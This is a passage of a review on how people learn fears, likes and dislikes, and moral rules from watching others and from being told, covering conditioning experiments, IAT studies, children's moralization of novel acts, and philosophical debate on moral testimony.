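Szczepanik also found that bodily responses after watching depended on declarative learning, meaning knowledge a person can state, such as which cue came with the shock. Empathy for the demonstrator apparently isn't enough if the observer hasn't noticed that link. Much the same is true of direct learning. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, Mertens and Engelhard (2020) examined 41 studies of whether people can learn to fear a cue without being aware of its link to the outcome, and found methodological problems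 in 39.

Olsson and Phelps's result with masked faces does not conflict with this. Their observers saw the faces clearly while learning and could have known which one was dangerous; the faces were masked only afterwards. A person might need to be aware of a link to learn it, yet later respond to a cue she barely sees.

### Giving something up, and knowing when

Fear learned by watching others also affects what people do. Previous experiments had found that it carries over to later choices between risky options. *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* (2024) found that threats people had only seen happen to someone else could influence avoidance when staying away from the cue meant giving up a benefit.

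In most of these experiments a simple cue signals the demonstrator's pain. But observers may also need to learn that a place is dangerous without any sign of when the harm will come. Knobloch, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning*, tested whether people can learn this by watching. The participants, 20 in the first experiment and 23 in the second, saw videos of a man who wore a cuff that delivered painful heat to his arm while he looked at a screen. The screen showed three grey bars, each with a coloured section. In each video a slider moved along one of the bars for 24 seconds. On one bar the man's pain came as the slider crossed the coloured section. On another it came at unpredictable moments, and on the third it never came.

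Participants then watched the sliders themselves and rated how certain they were that pain would come, from −100 (certainly no pain) to 100 (certainly pain). In the first experiment they wore no cuff and had to imagine being attached to it. In the second they wore one and had been told that it might hurt a little, though it never did. The table shows how much expected pain rose in the second experiment between a point just before the coloured section and the middle of it.

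| What happened to the man | Rise before watching the videos | Rise after watching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain came with the coloured section | 55.7 | 82.8 | +27.1 |
| Pain came at unpredictable moments | 31.6 | 54.7 | +23.1 |
| No pain | 48.2 | 23.5 | −24.7 |

After the videos, the rise was clearly greater for both painful bars than for the safe one, so participants had learned which bars were dangerous. They also expected more pain near the start of the unpredictable bar than near the start of the predictable one. Knobloch and colleagues conclude that people can learn from others both whether a threat will come and when.

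The evidence for "when" is weaker. After the videos, the rise was 28 points greater for the predictable bar than for the unpredictable one, but it was already 24 points greater before participants saw any videos. That earlier difference wasn't statistically reliable, but it suggests the videos added little. The coloured section of the unpredictable bar was also somewhat useful as a signal, since on average it overlapped with a little over half of the man's visible pain on that bar, compared with about three quarters on the predictable bar.

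The brain scans have a similar weakness. Compared with no pain, predictable pain produced a response in the amygdala, and unpredictable pain did not. But when Knobloch and colleagues compared the two kinds of pain directly, the difference they report was in the right hippocampus. They also recorded sweating, but only 13 participants had usable recordings for both phases. The study therefore shows that watching changed what people expected, but it doesn't establish whether watching made them sweat at the moving slider.

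## Do statements change beliefs, feelings or both?

Most of the experiments so far measured whether people expected harm after a cue or became aroused when they saw it. But people can also dislike a cue without expecting harm from it. For example, a patient who hears a grim diagnosis from a substitute doctor may dislike him, even though she will never see him again and expects no more bad news from him. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023) mention this "kill-the-messenger" effect in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*.

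Dislike can also outlast expectation. The volunteers who had almost stopped expecting a shock after an orange circle still disliked the circle. Gast and De Houwer (2013), in *The Influence of Extinction and Counterconditioning Instructions on Evaluative Conditioning Effects*, report that in most studies, repeatedly showing a disliked thing with nothing bad after it did not reliably reduce the dislike. A meta-analysis did find a reduction, though much of the dislike remained. This could matter for treating anxiety disorders. Engelhard, Leer and colleagues, in *Shaking that icky feeling*, write that learned disgust seems to play an important role in some of these disorders, and that much remains unknown about how to get rid of the disgust.

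### Liking changed by pairing and by telling

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something, caused by pairing it with something good or bad. The change is often modest. In *Shaping attitudes toward body-related cues via evaluative conditioning*, people's liking for cues paired with average-weight bodies rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while their liking for cues paired with obese bodies did not reliably change.

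In the instructed version, people only learn from someone else that a pairing exists or is coming. In 2006 De Houwer told participants that invented words such as "Bayram" and "Udibnon" would later appear with pleasant or unpleasant photos. He measured how much they liked the words before showing them any pairs.

He used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words. In one part, a participant presses the same key for Udibnon and for pleasant words, and another key for a second invented word and for unpleasant words. In another part, the invented words swap keys. Someone who has come to prefer Udibnon should be faster when it shares a key with pleasant words. To get a D score, researchers divide the difference in average response time between the two arrangements by the standard deviation of those times. If a person averages 700 milliseconds with one arrangement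 and 800 with the other, and the standard deviation is 250, the D score is 0.4. Psychologists use "implicit" for attitudes measured indirectly like this and "explicit" for attitudes that people report themselves.

De Houwer's participants preferred the words he had linked with pleasant photos. Gast and De Houwer then tested whether further instructions could undo such a preference. In their first experiment, 70 students read that one of two products, a toothpaste and a toilet paper, would appear with pleasant photos and the other with unpleasant ones. Some also read about a second phase in which the products would appear alone or the pairings would switch. The students rated the products without seeing any of the photos.

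Two further experiments used invented words and the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In one, 85 students read about the pairings, and in the other, 91 students saw ten pairings for each word. The table gives the average preference in standard deviations, combining the two IAT experiments.

| What participants read about a second phase | Preference in ratings | Preference on the IAT |
|---|---|---|
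| Nothing | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| The items would appear alone | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| The pairings would switch | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Announcing a switch weakened the preference on both measures. Announcing that the items would appear alone reduced only the ratings, and that effect disappeared when Gast and De Houwer looked only at students who remembered the instructions correctly.

Reading about the pairings and seeing them produced nearly the same preference on the IAT, but the comparison involved only about 50 people who had read nothing about a second phase, so it would probably have missed anything but a large difference. A more informative result is that the announced switch also weakened the preference in students who had seen the real pairings, which means words partly undid a liking that came from experience.

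The findings are mixed. Lipp and colleagues (2010) found that people's ratings changed only after the pairings themselves had changed, whether or not the experimenters had announced the change. Gast and De Houwer suspect that those participants paid little attention to the announcement, which said only that the pairings would be reversed. *Learning via instructions about observations* describes an experiment in which some people watched videos of a person reacting with pleasure or displeasure to certain items, while others only read that this would happen. Reading changed how much people liked the items, but less than watching did. The reactions in the videos were fairly strong, but the text called them only "positive" and "negative", so the readers may have imagined milder ones.

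### Links or beliefs

Association theories explain evaluative conditioning by links in memory, which vary in strength but are neither true nor false. If Udibnon keeps appearing with pleasant photos, thinking of Udibnon comes to activate the memory of the photos, or to bring up the pleasant feeling directly.

Propositional theories, which Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond defended in an influential 2009 article, treat learning as forming beliefs about how things are related. For example, pills and headaches occur together whether the pills cause headaches or cure them, so a simple mental link between the two would make people dislike the pills in either case. But someone who believes that the pills cure headaches should like them.

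The two kinds of theory differ most clearly in what they predict about implicit attitudes. Kurdi and Banaji (2019) set out these predictions in *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*, using association theories in which implicit attitudes change slowly and depend mainly on experience.

| Question | Association theories | Propositional theories |
|---|---|---|
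| Can a statement alone change an implicit attitude? | No, or less than pairings can | Yes |
| Do more pairings produce a stronger attitude? | Yes, gradually | Not necessarily, as a few may be enough |
| Does a verbal explanation of the pairings matter? | Little or not at all | Yes |
| Do pairings add anything to a statement? | Yes | Not if people understood and believed it |

Looser versions of the theories are harder to test. Raes and colleagues found that real shocks added only brief extra fear to a believable warning, and they argue that this result could not have refuted either side. Some association theorists hold that a warning makes people think of the cue and the shock together, which may be enough to create a link. But they don't say whether the link is then as strong as it can get, so real shocks might or might not strengthen it. Propositional theorists can say either that experience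 adds nothing to a clear, credible warning, or that experience makes people more certain the warning is true, and so more afraid.

If a warning creates a link, it could do so through its meaning or just by putting two words together. Mertens and colleagues think instructions are more likely to work through their meaning. If "the stove burns" frightened a child only because "stove" and "burns" occur together, then "the stove never burns" should frighten her too.

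An earlier experiment by Gast and De Houwer supported this. Participants saw pleasant photos beside a grey square and the number 1, and unpleasant photos beside a grey square and the number 2. They learned only later that the square had been covering one picture when the number was 1 and another when it was 2. They came to prefer the first picture, although no sentence had paired it with anything pleasant and they had to work out the connection themselves. An association theorist could still reply that they imagined the picture together with the pleasant photos as they worked this out.

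### Statements against repeated pairings

In 2017 Kurdi and Banaji compared learning from statements with learning from seeing pairings, in online experiments with 2,201 volunteers in the conditions described here. They tried to change attitudes towards five pairs of categories, including two invented groups (the Laapians and the Niffians), long and square faces, and young and elderly people. One group saw 37 pairings of category members with good or bad images. Another read that such pairings were coming but never saw them. A third read the statement and then saw 20 pairings, and a control group saw only the good and bad images. Everyone spent the same amount of time on the task.

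On an IAT given immediately afterwards, the statement changed attitudes more than the pairings did, and adding pairings to the statement did not reliably increase the effect. These results contradict the association theories' answers to the first and last questions in the table.

In their 2019 article, Kurdi and Banaji reanalyzed the same data to see how scores changed during the test, which had 40 trials with each arrangement of the keys. The attitudes they chose to teach ran against people's usual preferences, so the control group's scores are negative.

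| What people received | Average D score, first 10 trials | Average D score, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Control images | −0.37 | −0.22 |
| Pairings | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Statement | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Statement and pairings | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The statement's advantage over pairings shrank from 0.25 to 0.10 within a few minutes. Kurdi and Banaji conclude that attitudes from statements fade quickly while those from pairings last. But the scores of the control group, who had been taught nothing, also moved towards zero. Perhaps practice on the test weakens any preference, and the scores of people who saw pairings stayed steady because they started close to zero.

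A separate experiment with 606 people gives better evidence on this point, because participants took the test 15 minutes after learning. Compared with the control group, pairings shifted the D score by 0.40, a statement by 0.34, and both together by 0.44, with no reliable differences between the three. So the statement's early advantage had disappeared. All three effects were still present after the delay, although 15 minutes is a short time for an attitude to last.

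Association theorists would expect the effects of pairings to last longer than those of statements, but they would also expect them to last when a statement comes before the pairings. In the earlier experiments, the scores of people who received both a statement and pairings faded during the test about as fast as those of people who received only the statement. Kurdi and Banaji suggest that people who see pairings without an explanation have to work out the rule for themselves, and that people remember their own conclusions better than ones they are given. The 15-minute experiment gives this idea little support, because people who received both had the highest average score, though the difference was not reliable.

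Two other experiments in the 2019 article tested the remaining predictions. In one, 1,145 people saw between 4 and 24 pairings, and the number had no detectable effect on their implicit attitudes, even though four pairings took only about 10 seconds. In the other, people were told either that the pairings were random or that they revealed the true nature of the groups. This affected how much people learned from the pairings, but only if they were told before seeing them. Propositional theories do not readily explain why telling people afterwards had no effect, since a person who learns that the evidence was random should revise her belief.

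The first result counts against association theories only if they assume slow learning. Suppose each pairing moves an attitude 5% of the remaining distance to its limit, as in a slow version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Four pairings would then move it 19% of the way and 24 would move it 71% of the way, a difference that a study of this size should detect. If each pairing instead moves it half the remaining distance, four pairings already move it 94% of the way, so 20 more can add little.

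### A single damning fact

Statements about a person can change an implicit attitude even faster. In a 2015 study by Cone and Ferguson, which Kurdi and Banaji describe, participants formed a positive implicit attitude towards a man from a hundred statements about his behaviour. This attitude reversed after they learned one extremely bad thing about him, such as that he had molested a child.

Under the slow rule, one ordinary piece of bad news would barely change the attitude. If each good statement counts as +1, a hundred of them bring the attitude close to 1, and one fact that counts as −1 would lower it only to about 0.9. To push the attitude below zero in one step, a fact would have to count for more than 19 times as much as each good statement. An association theorist might accept that child abuse counts that much. A simpler explanation is that people took the abuse to reveal what the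 man was really like and reinterpreted the good statements about him.

The study shows that words can overturn an attitude built from words, but leaves open whether they can overturn one built from experience. People also change their minds more easily about strangers in an experiment than about groups they have known about all their lives. When Lai and colleagues (2016) retested the most successful ways of changing implicit attitudes towards African Americans, none still had an appreciable effect after 24 hours. Kurdi, Banaji and colleagues (2019) suggest that lasting change may come from retraining model-free values, which only new outcomes can change, in several contexts.

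### Pairings that people don't notice

If pairings create links automatically, they should change what people like even when people don't notice them. Forming a belief about a pairing, however, seems to require noticing it. In 2001 Olson and Fazio reported that people learned attitudes without being aware of the pairings in the surveillance task, which shows people pairings while they are busy with another task.

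In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran and colleagues (2021) publicly registered their plan, then repeated the study in several laboratories with 1,478 adults. Their result depended on how they decided who had been aware of the pairings. They found a small effect when they excluded people by Olson and Fazio's original criterion, but none when they used any of three other criteria. They therefore advise caution about using the task as evidence for unaware learning. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) later reanalysed the data, and an earlier version of their article, *Unaware attitude formation in the surveillance task?*, describes the replication's evidence as weak.

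The tests may be biased against finding unaware learning, as Ingendahl and colleagues argue about one standard procedure. To show that people can learn without noticing the pairings, researchers have to exclude everyone who noticed them, and the way they sort people can distort the liking scores of those who remain. Even so, the failure to find a robust effect in a large sample makes it unlikely that unnoticed pairings have much influence in this task.

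### What a fast answer shows about feeling

An implicit measure is harder to fake than a rating, although people can control their IAT scores to some extent. It therefore helps answer the objection that participants only say what the experimenter wants to hear, but a measure can be hard to fake without measuring feeling. Gast and De Houwer asked participants to keep the instructions in mind while they took the test. Someone silently rehearsing that Udibnon goes with pleasant photos will find it easy to press the same key for "Udibnon" and "happy", even if she feels nothing about Udibnon.

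The scores also predict behaviour only to a limited extent. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) combined studies that compared implicit measures with other responses, such as how people acted towards members of a group. In the 13 studies whose methods were best suited to finding a relationship, the average correlation was 0.37, so the scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in those responses. In the six least suitable studies, the average correlation was 0.02.

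*Implicit? What do you mean?*, a review of this research, recommends that psychologists stop using the word "implicit", partly to make theories more precise. It also distinguishes an evaluation, which is a response, from an attitude, which is the mental state thought to produce that response. The IAT records evaluations, and researchers have to infer attitudes from them.

Association theorists have a good reply to the experiments on statements. A statement may briefly bring "good" or "bad" to mind and speed up a person's sorting without changing any lasting attitude, which would explain why the advantage of statements fades. They can also point to studies, cited by Kurdi and Banaji, in which pairings affected implicit attitudes beyond what people had learned about how the paired things were related. For example, a person might know that a pill cures headaches and still, after seeing the two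 paired, be a little slower to sort the pill with pleasant words.

Propositional theorists can answer that a person who has to respond quickly may remember that the pill is related to headaches before she remembers that it cures them. They can add that pairings seem to have an effect mainly when people notice them, and that an explanation given beforehand changes this effect. Both findings are easier to understand if people learn from pairings by forming beliefs.

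Gast and De Houwer acknowledge, however, that their theory leaves a gap, because it is not entirely clear how a belief changes liking. A belief that Udibnon will appear with pleasant photos is not by itself a reason to like Udibnon, just as the patient's belief that the doctor brought bad news is not by itself a reason to dislike him. Ratings and sorting times cannot show whether the patient's dislike is a feeling or a judgement based on what she knows. Startle might help distinguish the two, since it sometimes stays high after an instruction has changed skin conductance, but the main experiments on evaluative statements did not measure it.

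## How people take on moral rules and evaluations from others

People often condemn acts they have never done, suffered or seen. Condemning someone involves judging that they did wrong, whereas a patient can dislike a doctor who brings bad news without thinking the doctor did anything wrong. Suppose a girl who has always eaten meat hears from a friend that eating animals is wrong. She may learn only that her friend condemns it, just as she might learn that another family forbids shoes indoors. Or she may come to judge that eating meat is wrong. She may also feel enough guilt or disgust at the sight of a burger to leave it uneaten.

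Researchers usually ask children whether an act is wrong, but a child who merely knows that the adult in the room disapproves may give the same answer as a child who is convinced. She is more likely to be convinced if she gives that answer to somebody else weeks later. To find out whether she is motivated to act on that belief, researchers have to watch what she does, preferably when doing the right thing requires some sacrifice.

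### Harmless acts on another planet

Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, studied how children come to condemn acts that seem to harm no one. They showed 120 seven-year-olds 12 pictures of aliens doing odd things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a big puddle. After each picture, the child said whether the act was "wrong" or "OK".

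The children were in four groups of 30. The experimenter told one group that each act was disgusting and gross, and another that it was angering and irritating. A third group heard neither statement but sat in a foul-smelling room, to test whether feeling disgusted would be enough by itself. A control group had neither the statements nor the smell.

Both kinds of statement roughly tripled the odds that a child would call an act wrong. On average, children who heard these statements condemned about 4.5 of the 12 acts. Children in the other two groups condemned between 3 and 4, going by the study's totals. The smell had no reliable effect, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

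In an earlier experiment, *Aliens behaving badly*, Rottman and Kelemen (2012) combined a smelly room with statements that the acts were disgusting, so they couldn't tell which had influenced the children's judgments. The later results suggest that it was mainly the statements. The smell was unrelated to the aliens' acts, while the statements described the acts themselves as disgusting. Similarly, when the monkeys watched another monkey panic, their distress lasted only if they could also see the snake. Children also don't condemn everything an adult criticises. When experimenters in the earlier study called the acts boring, children condemned them about as often as the later control group did.

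Rottman and colleagues then gave 30 other seven-year-olds reasons modelled on those children gave in the first experiment. The experimenter said that an act hurt others, was unfair to them, hurt the aliens themselves or was weird. These children condemned about 7 of the 12 acts. Claims about harm or unfairness to others had the strongest effect at first. Half the reasons fitted the acts badly, such as the claim that aliens hurt others by painting their own faces white, but these had as much effect as the more sensible ones.

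About three months later, 28 of the children judged the pictures again for a new experimenter, who made no comments. They condemned between 4 and 5 acts on average, still reliably more than the control group in the first experiment. This suggests that some of the judgements lasted, but the control group was made up of different children, who were seeing the pictures for the first time. The children's explanations no longer matched the reasons they had heard, so a judgement may last after a child has forgotten where it came from.

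Even on the first day, children often didn't mention what had influenced them. In the group that heard the acts were disgusting, only 6% of explanations for judging an act wrong mentioned disgust. About half of the explanations in the first experiment referred to harm or unfairness to others, and the pattern was much the same in all four groups. The children may have made up a reason afterwards, or they may have assumed that an act must hurt somebody if adults find it disgusting.

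If they assumed this, they may not have learned a new moral value. A girl who already thinks it wrong to hurt others can condemn face-painting as soon as she believes that it hurts them. She has learned a supposed fact about face-painting from the adult, much as a child warned about the stove learns to connect a pain she already knows to a new object.

### From one action to a rule

Children can also pick up a rule when nobody states one. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that three-year-olds inferred one from watching an adult who neither taught them nor said how anything should be done. The only hint was that the adult performed the action as if it were familiar rather than made up on the spot. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), children of this age inferred a rule even when nothing in the adult's words or behaviour suggested one, and then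 enforced it on others who "broke" it.

The tendency to correct others appears by eighteen months. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (2019), toddlers learned a simple game-like action from an adult and corrected people who did it differently.

A child who objects to someone else's mistake has learned more than what the adult did. She usually gains nothing by objecting, so she seems to want people to follow the rule. But the rule may only be about how to play a game, and a child can insist on it without thinking that people who play differently are bad.

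By the age of three, children also justify moral and conventional rules differently. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), pairs of three- or five-year-olds had to identify and punish a wrongdoer. When the offence was putting a yellow toy in a green box, they mostly cited the rule about yellow toys. When it was a moral offence, such as stealing, they gave different kinds of reasons.

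### How far a rule reaches

When a father tells his daughter off for bringing mud onto the carpet, she has to work out from a few examples whether the rule is narrow or wide. A narrow rule would forbid only bringing mud in, while a wide one would also forbid letting mud in, for example by not stopping the dog.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people can do this with the "size principle", which also helps to explain how they learn what words mean. Suppose the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of act, and the wide rule covers these and 8 others, making 12. The girl learns of three violations, and all of them fall under the narrow rule. If each violation is a random draw from everything the rule forbids, the probability of these three examples is:

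- under the narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64
- under the wide rule: (1/12)³ = 1/1,728

The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by (12/4)³, or 27 to 1. Under the wide rule, it would be a coincidence that none of them involved letting mud in. If the girl first thought the wide rule was nine times as likely as the narrow one, she should now think the narrow one is three times as likely as the wide one.

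This calculation assumes that the examples are independent and that every kind of forbidden act is equally likely to come up. Parents don't choose examples that way. If the father reacts to whatever his daughter does, and she has only brought mud in herself, he would have told her off on the same three occasions under either rule, so the examples favour neither. If instead four fifths of his complaints under the wide rule would be about bringing mud in, because that is easier to notice, the three examples favour the narrow rule by only about 2 to 1.

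People often need even fewer examples. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that after a single case of someone intentionally causing an outcome, participants inferred that the rule forbade causing it but not allowing it. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this comes from experience rather than an innate bias. People expect a new rule to be like the ones they already know, and most of those forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it. In the carpet example, one violation favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1, but if the girl's earlier experience makes that rule five times as likely to begin with, the odds rise to 15 to 1.

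Partington, Nichols and Kushnir apply the same kind of reasoning to rules that bind only members of one group. They argue that people can learn such rules from suitable examples without needing a deep-rooted tribal bias.

People who believe that much of morality is innate can reply that choosing between two simple rules is too easy a test. Children eventually understand self-defence, duress, negligence and the duty to rescue, and it is harder to show that they could learn all of this from the examples they meet. In any case, the girl can use the calculation only to work out what her father forbids, and she could do that correctly without thinking there is anything wrong with mud.

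### When an adult permits harm

The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana argue that even preschoolers see hitting as wrong because it harms the victim, and would still see it as wrong if an adult permitted it. On this view, children don't simply adopt adults' rules, though they do accept that an authority can change a convention, such as what to wear to school.

On this view, children come to understand harm largely by seeing and feeling its effects. Rottman and Young (2015) describe supporting evidence. Preschoolers judge an unfamiliar act immoral when they hear that it makes someone cry and see a picture of the victim, but they tend not to when they hear only that the act is forbidden.

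Children can also resist pressure to approve of harm. Li's (2022) dissertation, *Trust and Skepticism*, describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which other children indicated that hitting was good. Only 20% of the American preschoolers tested went along with them on any of four occasions.

Li's own experiment shows that children resist less when they don't know exactly what happened. She told stories to 379 children aged three to five and 180 adults, in the United States and China. In each story, one child made another cry by doing something that Li described only with an invented word, such as "mibbing". Participants then watched a video of a woman talking about the story. In one version, she said mibbing was good because it let the child who did it play with a new toy. In another, she said it was good because she got to decide. In the control version, she only repeated facts from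 the story.

| What the woman said | Children who called the act bad | Adults who called it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the story | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| "Good", because she decides | 57.4% | 94.4% |
| "Good", because of what the child gained | 48.2% | 98.9% |

The appeal to authority became less effective with age. Among five-year-olds, it made no reliable difference in the United States and had only a small effect in China, while the appeal to a benefit still worked in both countries.

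Many of these children gave a different verdict themselves, so they had learned more than that an adult approved. But they may not have come to think that harm is acceptable. "Mibbing" could mean snatching a toy or winning a race, either of which might make another child cry. When an adult says it was good, a child may reasonably guess that it was something more like winning the race. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Turiel and Smetana, but it does show that a young child's sense that harm is wrong gives her limited protection against bad advice when she has to rely on an adult to know what happened.

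Critics object that the distinction ties morality too closely to harm. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), among others, found that people can condemn acts with no obvious victim. Turiel's defenders can answer that these people believe the acts cause some hidden harm, and the explanations children gave for condemning the aliens fit that answer. But the explanations also fit the view that people reach a verdict first and mention harm because it is the most acceptable reason.

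Authority also seems to matter more in some cases of harm than the distinction suggests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* entry, most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but cultures differ on whether people may use force to defend their honour or because an authority orders it. Li also cites a study by Noh and colleagues of Korean children aged 6 to 12. Their mothers' disapproval affected whether the children thought it was all right to call a friend a bad name to stop him from climbing onto a roof and hurting himself. Children may therefore judge plain cases such as hitting to be wrong whatever adults say, but look to adults when one harm prevents another.

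### Whose word children take

It is hard to check whether someone is usually right about morality. If a friend recommends slot machines, a woman can count her wins and losses, but she has no comparable way to check a friend's view on whether eating meat is wrong. Children seem to decide whose moral judgment to trust partly by what the person is like. Danovitch and Keil (2007, 2008) found that children consider emotionally sensitive people better at solving moral dilemmas than very knowledgeable people. Li reports that they also prefer to ask people who have been helpful or kind for moral advice.

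Children don't always believe the kinder person. In *Trait or testimony* (2019), 123 children aged four to eight heard about a nice person who criticised a painting and a mean person who praised it. They sided with the mean person about the painting and said they would ask that person about another one, but they chose the nice person as a friend. They may simply prefer praise to criticism. The study also tested opinions about art rather than morality, so children might choose differently if the mean person were excusing cruelty.

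Agreement among adults seems to add less weight to a moral claim than one might expect. In *The Role of Adult Testimony in Children's Moral Decision Making*, Han and Harris (2017) had 124 children aged three to five judge unfamiliar moral offences. The children judged them correctly on their own, but contrary statements from either one or three adults influenced children of all ages. Li notes that children sometimes treat a single adult's moral claim as no less reliable than a group's. This makes some sense, because three people who approve of an act may all be repeating the same opinion, whereas three people who have each looked inside a box provide better evidence of its contents than one.

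Li also asked 261 children aged four to six to compare a speaker who thought for herself with one who relied on what someone had told her. Some children heard the speakers judge acts such as pushing, and others heard them say what was inside a container. In both cases, Chinese children tended to think that the independent speaker had the better reason, while American children had no clear preference. Adults in both countries rejected reliance on others for moral questions but not for factual ones, a distinction that young children don't seem to make.

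### From verdicts to behaviour

Few experiments test whether a moral statement has a lasting effect on what children do. Rottman, Zizik and colleagues (2020), in *The moral, or the story?*, came closer than most. They asked children to divide eight stickers or temporary tattoos between two absent children, one of whom had done three times as much work as the other. Some split them equally, and others gave more to the harder worker. The researchers then made a case for whichever principle the child had not followed, and a different experimenter gave the child a similar task.

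Some children would have switched anyway, so the researchers first measured how many switched after hearing only facts about beavers. They then tried stories about beavers who change how they share out wood, a 59-word spoken statement about the two children and their stickers, and finally a story or video about a teacher giving out prizes in an art class.

| What children heard | Switched the same day | Switched about three weeks later |
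|---|---|---|
| Facts about beavers (32 children, aged 6 to 8) | 22% | – |
| Story about beavers sharing wood (70 children, aged 6 and 7) | 23% | – |
| Short statement about the stickers (101 children, aged 6 and 7) | 67% | – |
| Story or video about an art class (77 children, aged 6 to 8) | 47% | 59% |

Most of the children had understood the beaver stories. About three quarters said that beavers should share wood the way the book recommended, but most didn't apply the lesson to how children should share stickers. Similarly, a television episode about a three-legged dog was meant to teach tolerance of people with disabilities, but most of the kindergarten children who watched it didn't apply the message to people, and some became less tolerant.

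The art-class story worked about as well as the video, so how closely the lesson matched the task probably mattered more than whether it was a story. Emotional and reasoned appeals also had similar effects. For example, the short statement worked about equally well whether it said that the other way of dividing stickers upset people or that it made no sense.

The change after three weeks is promising, but Rottman and colleagues compared it with the 22% who had switched within a single session. More children might change their minds over three weeks even without a lesson. The 22% is also uncertain because it comes from 7 of 32 children, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 10% and 40%. The later increase was mostly among children who had heard the case for rewarding work, which children tend to favour more as they grow older anyway. The lasting effect is more convincing for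 equal sharing, since two thirds of the children who had heard the case for it still chose it at the later session.

Children actually divided the prizes rather than only giving an opinion, but they had nothing to gain or lose because the prizes were for other people. Rottman and colleagues chose such a task deliberately, since children with a personal stake become more selfish and don't always follow their own principles. The experiment therefore shows that a statement can change the principle children apply to others, but not that they would give up something of their own to follow it.

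Some other studies did ask children to give something up. In one by Larsen and colleagues (2018), children aged four to six shared more of their own things after a story about a child who learned to share, but not after the same story about a raccoon. Rottman, Young and Kelemen mention an experiment by Rushton (1975) in which an adult's statement had a stronger effect on how children behaved towards others two months later. They cite Bryan and Walbek (1970) as contrary evidence. But most children already believe that sharing is good, so these studies show only that words can strengthen an existing motive, not create a new one.

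It is also unclear whether people feel an aversion to an act before or after they judge it wrong. In surveys by Rozin and colleagues, disgust predicted moral objections to meat better than concern about health did. The disgust may have led to the objections, but other survey results suggest that it usually comes afterwards. An experiment could help settle this by measuring both feelings and judgements repeatedly after people hear a moral argument.

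The clearest example of words leading to a lasting and difficult change comes from outside the laboratory. Hussar and Harris (2010) studied children who had become vegetarians in meat-eating families. Li describes how someone outside the family can persuade such children by raising concerns about animal welfare. The children then have to refuse food that the people around them eat and approve of. But they were not randomly assigned to hear about animal welfare, and many others must have heard the same arguments and kept eating meat. The ones who stopped may already have cared unusually strongly about animals.

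## Can a moral view be taken on trust?

A woman asks a friend when the last train leaves. The friend, who takes it every week, says ten past eleven, and the woman believes her. Over dinner, the woman mentions she has started to wonder whether eating meat is wrong. Her friend says it is. The woman has always found her friend's judgement sound, so she believes this too. Unlike the children who gave up meat after hearing about animal welfare, she has heard no reasons for her belief.

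Most people would find nothing odd about taking a factual belief on someone's word, but many philosophers find something odd about taking a moral belief that way. *Moral Testimony* (Fletcher, 2016) compares two answers. "It's on 21st Street, Ruth told me" is a good reply to someone looking for a stadium, but "It's wrong to watch boxing, Ruth told me" sounds like a joke or a remark about Ruth.

Moral deference means holding a moral view because another person holds or states it. It is pure when the speaker gives only a verdict and the listener relies on nothing else. If the friend had described how farmers keep pigs, and the woman had drawn her own conclusion, she would have relied on her friend only for the facts. Pure cases are rarer than they look. Suppose two people agree that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain. Fletcher points out that when one of them says "eating fish is wrong",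 the other can take this as evidence that fish feel pain and conclude for herself that eating them is wrong.

Pessimists think there is a problem with pure moral deference, at least in adults with normal abilities, though few say it is always wrong. Optimists think it is no more troubling than relying on other people about anything else. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends the moderate view that moral deference needs a special justification, unlike letting a friend work out the tip.

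The philosopher Sarah McGrath saw a puzzle here for moral realists, who believe there are moral facts that a person may or may not know. If there are such facts, some people should know more of them than others, and asking those people about morality should be as ordinary as asking a geographer about rivers. It doesn't seem ordinary, so perhaps there are no such facts. Realists can deny that asking is odd, or they can look for something that a moral view needs and that a person can't get just by being told the answer.

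### Can testimony pass on moral knowledge?

People believe one another mainly because they can learn something that way. The woman can learn from her friend only if she has good reason to think her friend is reliable. That is hard to establish on moral questions, because thoughtful people disagree about them. McGrath argues that the only way to check whether someone answers hard moral questions correctly is to reason about them oneself. On this argument, the friend's word cannot give the woman moral knowledge.

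Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) replies that this would discredit the woman's own judgement just as much, since she can't check her judgement against the moral facts either. People also believe what others say they have seen, although they can test other people's eyesight only by using their own. McShane (2019, *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*) defends a "No Difference Thesis", that moral testimony justifies beliefs in the same way as any other testimony. Some theories of testimony require the listener to have independent evidence that the speaker is reliable and others do not, but McShane argues that all the main ones support the thesis.

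Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, describes a man with amnesia who finds out that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would seem odd for him to take up the view again for that reason alone, though he could relearn his wife's name that way. Distrust of the speaker can hardly be the problem, since he would be relying on his own earlier judgment.

Disagreement is harder to dismiss. Sliwa agrees that something is wrong with taking a friend's word on whether eating meat is wrong, but she thinks the problem is that the question is controversial, so another equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. The owner of a disputed Monet has the same problem if he asks only one of the experts who disagree about whether it is genuine. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that people are suspicious of deferring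 to someone who is no better placed to judge than they are. If few people are much better judges of morality than the rest, this could answer McGrath's puzzle without denying that there are moral facts.

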